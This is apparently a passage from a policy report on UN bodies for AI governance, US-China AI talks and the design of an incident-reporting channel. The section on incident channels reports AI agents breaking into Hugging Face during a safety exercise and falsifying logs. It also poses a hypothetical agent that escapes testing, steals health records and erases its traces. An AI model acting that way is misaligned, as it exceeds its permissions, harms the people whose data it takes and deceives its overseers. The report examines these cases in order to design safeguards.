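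The Panel's main task is to write a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", in the words of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It can add shorter briefs on particular themes, and its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel analyses existing research and has no mandate to test models itself, so it knows only what developers, safety institutes and outside researchers are willing to share about the most advanced systems.

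The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion: safe and trustworthy systems; gaps in capacity; social, economic and cultural implications; the compatibility of different countries' approaches; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. Participants discuss these subjects and share experience, but the resolution gives them no power to make decisions.

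#### Money and missing subjects

The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. UN staff must support them "within existing resources", and the Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, and two offices in the UN Secretariat provide the Dialogue's secretariat. Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Relying on voluntary contributions exposes the two bodies to donors' priorities, although disclosure at least lets outsiders see who the donors are.

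Military AI is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue. A negotiating draft from June 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Global Digital Compact as limited to the non-military domain. The next draft, of 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution itself, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The final version also applies it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so neither can later take up military AI on its own initiative.

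The resolution does not mention frontier models either. Neither body can investigate a complaint or require a government or company to hand over information. An order restraining a race would have to perform five functions, and resolution 79/325 provides for two of them: wide participation and a shared account of the risks. The other three (specific limits, verification and consequences) would need another agreement.

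### The vote on the Panel's members

When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 people Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended, the United States this time asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 member states not taking part. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, AP (2026) reported.

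Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and the United States made the same objection to the Dialogue. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no authority over anyone and forbids it to prescribe policy, so the first two objections make more sense as objections to what UN bodies on AI might become. The complaint about selection is more specific. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly then voted on Guterres's list as a whole. Ukraine, which supported the Panel but abstained, objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned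 bank. According to the UN's account, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

The Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The two Americans are helping to write an assessment that their government tried to stop. Their participation gives the findings some standing in Washington, but less than if the government had nominated and defended the scientists.

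On the day of the vote, China's representative wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

### What the Panel found

The Panel published a preliminary report days before the Geneva session. Besides its estimates of computing power and its warning that control of AI agents lags behind their capabilities, the report covers seven areas, from the economy and security to human rights, culture and child safety. Tanner and colleagues point out that the report documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experts also discuss AI-generated sexual abuse material and the environmental cost of data centres.

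On dangerous capabilities, the Panel noted that nobody has robust ways of evaluating autonomous agents. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the Panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found them fragmented, largely voluntary and concentrated at company level. The summit texts fit that description.

The Panel's report, like the International AI Safety Report, describes the evidence dilemma that governments face. Participants in an expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought views on the risks were converging across international forums, partly because of these two reports. But Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and both reports summarise much the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

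Some academics question whether the Panel is independent enough. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others published a critique two days after the presentation in Geneva and stated in its title that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Tanner and colleagues list the critique among their sources. Publishing working rules of the kind Britain asked for would be the obvious answer. Before its next annual report, the Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments will probably be the most useful for assessing the forums.

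### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The UN launched the Dialogue at a short meeting in New York in September 2025 and held the first full session at Geneva's Palexpo centre in July 2026. Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that over 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

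The schedule left little time for each subject. On the first morning, the Panel had an hour to present its report, then ministers and other senior officials spoke for two hours and other participants for one, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The thematic sessions covered AI's opportunities and implications; divides between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights.

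Guterres opened the session with its strongest language, saying that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that drew up the UN Charter. Costa Rica made the most practical suggestion, that governments agree before the 2027 session on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reporting and methods of testing models in many languages. These steps would not limit what anyone may build, but such a limit would need the same definitions, as would the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on two months later.

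#### Who spoke for the two powers

Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States, talked about growth, adoption and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Her rank was modest for a meeting that over 60 ministers attended. Still, the United States played a more active role than the February vote might have suggested, because it spoke at a forum whose existence it had called an overreach.

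Tanner and colleagues do not name a Chinese speaker in their account of Geneva, so readers cannot use it to compare the speakers' ranks. They report that China opened its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai ten days after the Dialogue ended. There, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the international AI organisation that Beijing has proposed.

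#### Counting the participants

Published attendance figures for the session range from "over 100" countries to all 193 UN members. The organisers' figure, published on the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, is that 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats that figure and gives a total of more than 3,000 participants.

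*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the higher figure, reporting representatives from more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German foundation FES, likewise reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries, including experts, academics and company staff. Probably 163 governments sent delegations, while the participants came from a few more countries. Some of the higher numbers may also include people who registered but did not attend.

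Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the lowest count, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. This count comes from an event held immediately after the session, where the co-chairs spoke, and was probably provisional. All 193 member states were invited, but the organisers' figure implies that about 30 did not attend, contrary to the claim by Tanner and colleagues that all 193 sat at the same table.

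#### Why the outcome is a summary

The Dialogue did not end with a declaration, because resolution 79/325 does not provide for one. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary of each session. López and Tammsaar listened to the speeches, collected suggestions from the thematic sessions and decided what to include. No government had to accept the wording, so none could block it, and the summary does not bind any of them, even politically. The 163 delegations therefore did not have to negotiate a text, which they could not have done in two days. But the summary is also not evidence of what the United States or China accepts.

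The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them requires sustained investment.
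- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Three of the four areas correspond to themes in the programme. The fourth area is cooperation, and the programme's remaining theme, safe, secure and trustworthy AI, has no area of its own. The co-chairs may have found less agreement on safety than on the other themes, or they may have treated it as part of all of them. None of the four areas contains a prohibition. Civil society groups had asked for red lines in the summary, including prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

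Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe were mildly positive about Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Chatham House sees the most promise in the session's "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to link existing initiatives so that their rules and tests fit together, but adds that the plan cannot bind the United States or China.

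### New York in 2027, and a Russian resolution

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to co-chair it.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have a harder job than their predecessors because they are the first who must seek governments' agreement on wording. Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The United States will have to decide whether to negotiate, object or stay away, and China will have to show how much it wants on safety as well as on development.

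The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, at which members may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report noted an imbalance between the two, since the terms of the Panel's members run until February 2029 but only one more meeting of the Dialogue is assured. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and Chatham House warns that his successor, though unable to abolish the Dialogue, could give it low priority.

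On 24 November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft entitled, in translation, "Support for the functioning" of the Panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, an early sign of how contentious these consultations may become. China, India and Brazil were among those voting for it, according to Nakanune.ru, a Russian news site. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

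Despite the draft's title, the vote was a poor measure of support for the two bodies. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few states and companies and calls for wider access to the technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, told Sputnik, which the Russian state owns, that Western countries resisted mainly on technology sharing and development aid. Russian reports identify the 57 opponents only as Western states and omit their reasons, which may include reluctance to support any text drafted by Moscow and co-sponsored by Belarus and North Korea, among others. Even so, a text about the Panel and the Dialogue received 38 fewer votes than the Panel's members had nine months earlier, which suggests that governments agree less on what the bodies are for than on having them.

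### The Security Council

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can discuss military uses of AI and adopt binding decisions, but so far it has used its main meetings on AI for speeches.

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a second meeting in December 2024. South Korea's president led an open debate in September 2025, with Bengio among the speakers. By then members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Late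 that year, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and security, according to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

The meeting of 23 September 2026 drew the most attention, because the heads of leading AI companies addressed it the day before Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in Washington. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if poorly managed, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

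Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei also asked for common standards for testing models, better means of evaluation and verification, an international system for reporting serious incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. This list includes a limit and a way to check compliance, which is more than any Assembly resolution on civilian AI contains.

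Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that developers are trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" made by the companies, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him. If he is right, governments could slow the race by regulating their own companies without waiting for a treaty, but his argument does not address the fear of a foreign rival.

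The two powers then took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios of the White House opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Fu Cong called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews, a Russian technology site, which took him to mean the United States. Fu's requests were general, and in these accounts he did not offer a limit China would accept on its own developers, so his speech is better evidence of which forum China prefers than of its willingness to restrain them.

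### Votes on military AI

The General Assembly deals with military AI separately, through its First Committee on disarmament. In July 2024 Fu Cong promised broad Chinese support for a resolution on the subject, and that December both powers voted for the one the Assembly adopted, resolution 79/239.

The United States had changed its position by late 2025. The Assembly then voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to adopt a follow-up text arranging informal exchanges in Geneva about military AI. The United States voted against it, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither opposed the text nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

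A new resolution on nuclear weapons divided states more evenly. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not. Joe Biden had endorsed the principle of human control with Xi a year earlier, so the American vote does not prove opposition to the principle. The resolution presents human control as a measure until the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states often resist texts with that aim.

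These votes show that the United States changed its position in the few months after August 2025, when the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue passed by consensus.

The division between civilian and military bodies is a problem. Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI and resolution 79/325 excludes military AI, but a single frontier model can write business software for one customer and look for flaws in an enemy's networks for another. If an AI agent from a private laboratory broke into a foreign defence system, diplomats would first have to argue about which UN process could discuss it. Progress on the military side is also slow. In November 2026, UN talks on regulating AI weapons were delayed until 2028, according to 72news.ru, citing the Russian newspaper Vzglyad.

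### Votes and positions of the two powers

The results give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Date | Text or meeting | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, safe and trustworthy AI | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Led the drafting | Adopted without a vote |
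| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Adopted without a vote |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239, military AI | For | For | Adopted by vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, Panel and Dialogue | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Adopted without a vote |
| Late 2025 | Follow-up resolution on military AI | Against | For, or did not vote | 167–5–5 |
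| Late 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | Against | Did not vote against | 118–9–44 |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | Against | For | 117–2–2 |
| September 2026 | Security Council meeting on AI | Opposed a global regulator | Called for stronger regulatory frameworks | No vote |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and Dialogue, Second Committee | Not named in reports; Western states opposed it | For | 79–57–42; full Assembly due to consider it in December |

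## What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

The American and Chinese governments have talked directly about AI since 2024, apart from a gap of about two years. The talks have covered nuclear weapons, military decisions and accidents involving AI agents, which the summits and the Global Dialogue either exclude or treat only in general terms. They have produced no binding agreement, and the broadest promise on military AI is not in writing.

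### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. The two governments held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American technology restrictions.

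Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The newsletter AI Safety in China attributes the statement to the Geneva talks. That is plausible, although American officials had also publicly urged China to make such a promise.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the AI systems that might shape that decision, such as software that analyses satellite images for signs of an attack. Both sides also gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide. Still, both governments endorsed the same specific principle, and each can remind the other of it. They then held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

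### Beijing and New York, 2026

The talks resumed because of Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. His statement, published on gov.cn, included no date or agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit.

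Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Trump claimed in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that this confidence gave the president more freedom to approve discussions.

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held the first round with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Chinese state news agency's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later called the New York round the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue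 on AI* (2026). The qualification is needed because the Geneva meeting took place earlier.

The new mechanism put higher-ranking officials in charge of the AI talks than in 2024 and made the talks part of a regular series of meetings. But it also tied them to the trade dispute, so they could stop if the trade talks broke down. At the summit that followed, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months.

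Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, a direct line for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). People involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November. Their comments appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

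### Two texts from one summit

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a joint text on AI. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own account. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording, as translated by AFP and published in The Straits Times.

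| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The leaders agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | In November |
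| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The commitments are almost the same, and the main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers. The Trump administration uses the term as a new name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. They would still need to agree on what the term covers before defining an incident.

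Neither text requires a government to send a warning or limits what its developers may build. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but he did not propose a limit either.

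Beijing also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention. Officials from both sides discussed these subjects in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, partly because of differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum could also matter for AI, because if an AI agent got into a military network, officers would probably want to speak to other officers rather than wait for the treasury secretary.

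### Shenzhen and the unwritten military understanding

Bessent raised expectations for the next Trump-Xi meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. In New York on 10 November, he said that the US-China AI Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would extend the talks beyond accidents to how companies develop AI. No published result from the Shenzhen meeting mentions pre-release testing.

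Bessent instead announced an agreement on military AI. He described it in two ways in his CNBC interview of 20 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

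The first rule would require a person to take part when a ship's defence system chose which incoming missile to shoot down, a choice that may have to be made in seconds. The second would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let software pick the targets.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that their countries should cooperate to prevent the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account covers AI of every kind, and it gives Xi's proposal but not Trump's answer. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

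The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. Trump and Xi did issue a joint statement with Vladimir Putin at the three countries' first summit, in Shenzhen. It covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects, but The Korea Times does not list AI as one of them. Xi may have agreed to less than Bessent described, or both governments may have wanted to avoid a text that their armed forces would have to interpret. For now, the Lima statement is better evidence of what both governments accept, even though it covers only nuclear weapons.

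#### The round reported for 27 November

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that Washington and Beijing had confirmed another AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. By early December there was no public confirmation that the meeting had taken place, and no known result. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the round.

It is also possible that the two governments consider the promised exchange complete. When the White House said in September that the exchange would happen "by November", The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen meeting.

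### What an incident channel needs

Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The country whose model caused the problem would have to report it first. The information would pass from the company to its own government and then to the other government, and it could be held up at either stage.

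The first requirement is therefore domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But those reports go to state authorities, who are not responsible for diplomacy with China. Since late 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI model can behave dangerously without causing a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense.

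Some people in both countries support going further. Gong Ke, the Chinese strategist who opposed a general slowdown at the Hong Kong forum, suggested mandatory incident reports modelled on those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try out cooperation with China first, since Washington might move more slowly. A state could help develop reporting methods, but it could not speak for the American armed forces or intelligence agencies.

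The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. If it is too low, officials will receive so many minor reports that they may miss an important one. If it is too high, they won't use the channel until the damage is done. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, a threshold that would exclude many of the intrusions covered by Triolo's.

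Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Washington and Beijing could reasonably warn each other about accidents and about attacks by criminals. Neither is likely to report an attack by its own intelligence service, so a channel meant to cover all deliberate attacks would probably miss those.

Both countries also need named contacts on duty at all hours. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutions. Technical staff can compare server records, which a treasury secretary cannot, but they have no authority to call off a military response. Sisson therefore wants both leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly named the people who would staff the channel.

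玉渊谭天 lists the deadline for sending a notice among the points to settle, together with the information to share and what happens if a government fails to send one. The deadline needs a defined starting point. If it runs from the moment a company discovers the problem, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. One answer would be a short first message, followed by a fuller report.

Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides handle sensitive information. A useful warning has to describe what an AI agent did and how it got in, but that description could also reveal what the newest models can do or point to a software flaw that could be exploited elsewhere. The governments could agree on a standard form that leaves out model designs and training methods, and on a rule that the recipient may use the contents only to contain the incident. However, neither government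 could easily check that the other's spies followed that rule.

### An American agent in a Chinese government system

Two incidents in 2026, neither involving China, suggest how such a case might begin. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The other incident was the OpenAI breach of the Australian government portal, which holds health data.

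Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent leaves the test environment without being told to and enters a similar health portal run by a Chinese province. It finds a weakness in the portal, copies some records and deletes traces of its visit.

The administrators in China notice first. They see an intrusion from servers in the United States, stolen health records and an attempt to cover it up, all of which look like espionage. Their colleagues in the security services start to look for other break-ins and may prepare a response, while the American government still knows nothing about the incident.

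The company may not know either. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. In the Chinese case, a similar delay would leave the province's investigators to draw their own conclusions for more than a week. The falsified logs would slow the company's search and make its eventual account less convincing.

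Once the company understands what has happened, it stops the agent, preserves its records and reports to an American authority, where officials decide whether the incident meets the threshold for notifying China. It does under Triolo's test, because the agent entered a system without permission, but it might not under Chan's, because the portal kept working and nobody was hurt. The theft of health records from a government system is a good argument for Triolo's lower threshold, since the danger comes from what the other side believes about the intrusion as well as from the damage.

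The American contact then sends a first notice to the Chinese contact. It should include the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the systems it entered, the data it copied and whether it is still active. Chinese technicians can check these details against their own records, block the addresses and look for copies of the agent. They also need to know about the weakness in the portal to repair it, though American officials might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw their own intelligence services could use.

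A detailed match would show that the Americans know about the intrusion, but not that nobody in Washington ordered it, because a spy agency would know the same details. Timing is better evidence, because a spy who reports a break-in before the victim notices it loses access to the target and gains nothing. An early warning is therefore more believable than one that arrives after an accusation, which gives governments a reason to report quickly, even with incomplete facts. A late notice through the channel should carry little weight, because a government caught spying could try to blame a runaway AI agent.

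The same steps apply if a Chinese company's agent enters an American system, but several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. If someone in a third country builds an agent from one of these models and it enters an American system, the developer may never learn of the intrusion and cannot switch the agent off. Beijing could truthfully say it had nothing to report. A channel for incidents involving "its models" would have to specify whether downloaded copies count.

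#### Keeping the line open

Even a well-designed channel fails if one side stops using it. Under a 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, these meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, the Pentagon said China had refused a call between the defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

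Beijing has treated military contact as something it can withdraw in protest. A channel run by technicians, with a rule that it stays open during political disputes, might fare better than one tied to ministers' visits. The trade mechanism is poorly suited to hosting such a channel because its meetings depend on the state of the wider relationship.

### The channel, the summits and the UN bodies

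The table compares the direct talks with the other two settings on the five functions.

| Function | AI summits | UN bodies on civilian AI | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation by both powers | Both signed the main text at two of four summits | Both attend, but the United States voted against the Panel's members | Both presidents, plus Bessent and He |
| Shared account of the risks | International AI Safety Report; the United States did not back the second edition | Scientific Panel's reports | Private exchange of views |
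| Specific limits | None on governments; companies set their own thresholds | None | Human control of nuclear use; wider military limit unwritten |
| Verification | None | None | None agreed |
| Consequences | None | None | None agreed |

The direct talks do best on participation, because the participants can commit their governments and do not have to find wording that suits dozens of other governments. They do worse than the other forums on science, because the two sides have published no joint assessment and no independent experts review what they tell each other. 玉渊谭天 proposes that the talks begin with a common scale for classifying risks. The Scientific Panel, which has members from both countries, could supply much of the material for that scale.

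The talks have gone further than the UN's civilian bodies in setting limits, but only for military decisions. The incident channel does not restrict development. Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that a notification system works only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, doubts that there is much room for this. He told a panel that the September results may be nearly the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

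The channel could provide a little verification. If a foreign agent breaks into a government's systems, that government can eventually tell whether a warning came and whether it was accurate. If no warning came, it could withhold its own notices in response. This works only for incidents that cross the border. If a model escapes from its test environment in California and harms nobody abroad, China may never hear of it. Reporting the escape would show Beijing a good deal about American capabilities, which Trump has said he does not want to share.

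## Whether all states or a few should make the rules

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave the other 191 UN members with no say in rules that affect them. China's government, the UN Secretary-General and many developing countries want an order centred on the UN, where every state has a seat. Britain in 2023, and many researchers who have written about the future of the AI summits, preferred to start with a small group of leading states. The disagreement is not simply between China and the West. Zeng Yi, a Beijing computer scientist, co-leads a programme that has published a long argument for the UN-centred order, but he also co-wrote, with 29 others, a detailed plan for a small group.

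### The case for a UN-centred order

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative's central claim is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. China asked governments to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to their level of risk. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported talks within the UN on a new institution to govern AI.

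The programme that Zeng leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University belongs to the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly meeting in Wuzhen. Its fullest argument for the UN is in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Chinese companies and institutes contributed, as did several foreign academics. Together with what Chinese and UN officials have said, the reasoning is roughly this:

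1. AI causes harm across borders, so no country can protect itself with national rules alone.
2. When small groups write rules separately, the rules conflict and most countries belong to none of the groups.
3. Governments are more willing to follow rules that they helped to write as equals.
4. Countries without chips and expertise have little reason to accept limits unless they also gain access to the technology.
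5. Only the UN gives every state an equal seat, so the main rules should come from there.

The claim about borders is sound, but the report's figures support it only weakly. It cites an EU agency's count of 11,079 cyberattacks between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322 (about 3%) affected several EU countries. The count covers all cyberattacks, with or without AI. The way AI spreads is better evidence. Anyone can download a published model, and Chinese companies have trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. If a few leading states agreed on strict limits, some of the restricted work could move to countries outside the agreement. An effective rule may therefore need the cooperation of states that will never build a frontier model.

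*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The seven members of the G7 had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. Natorski (2025) draws on that report in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that many parts of the world have a deficit in AI governance.

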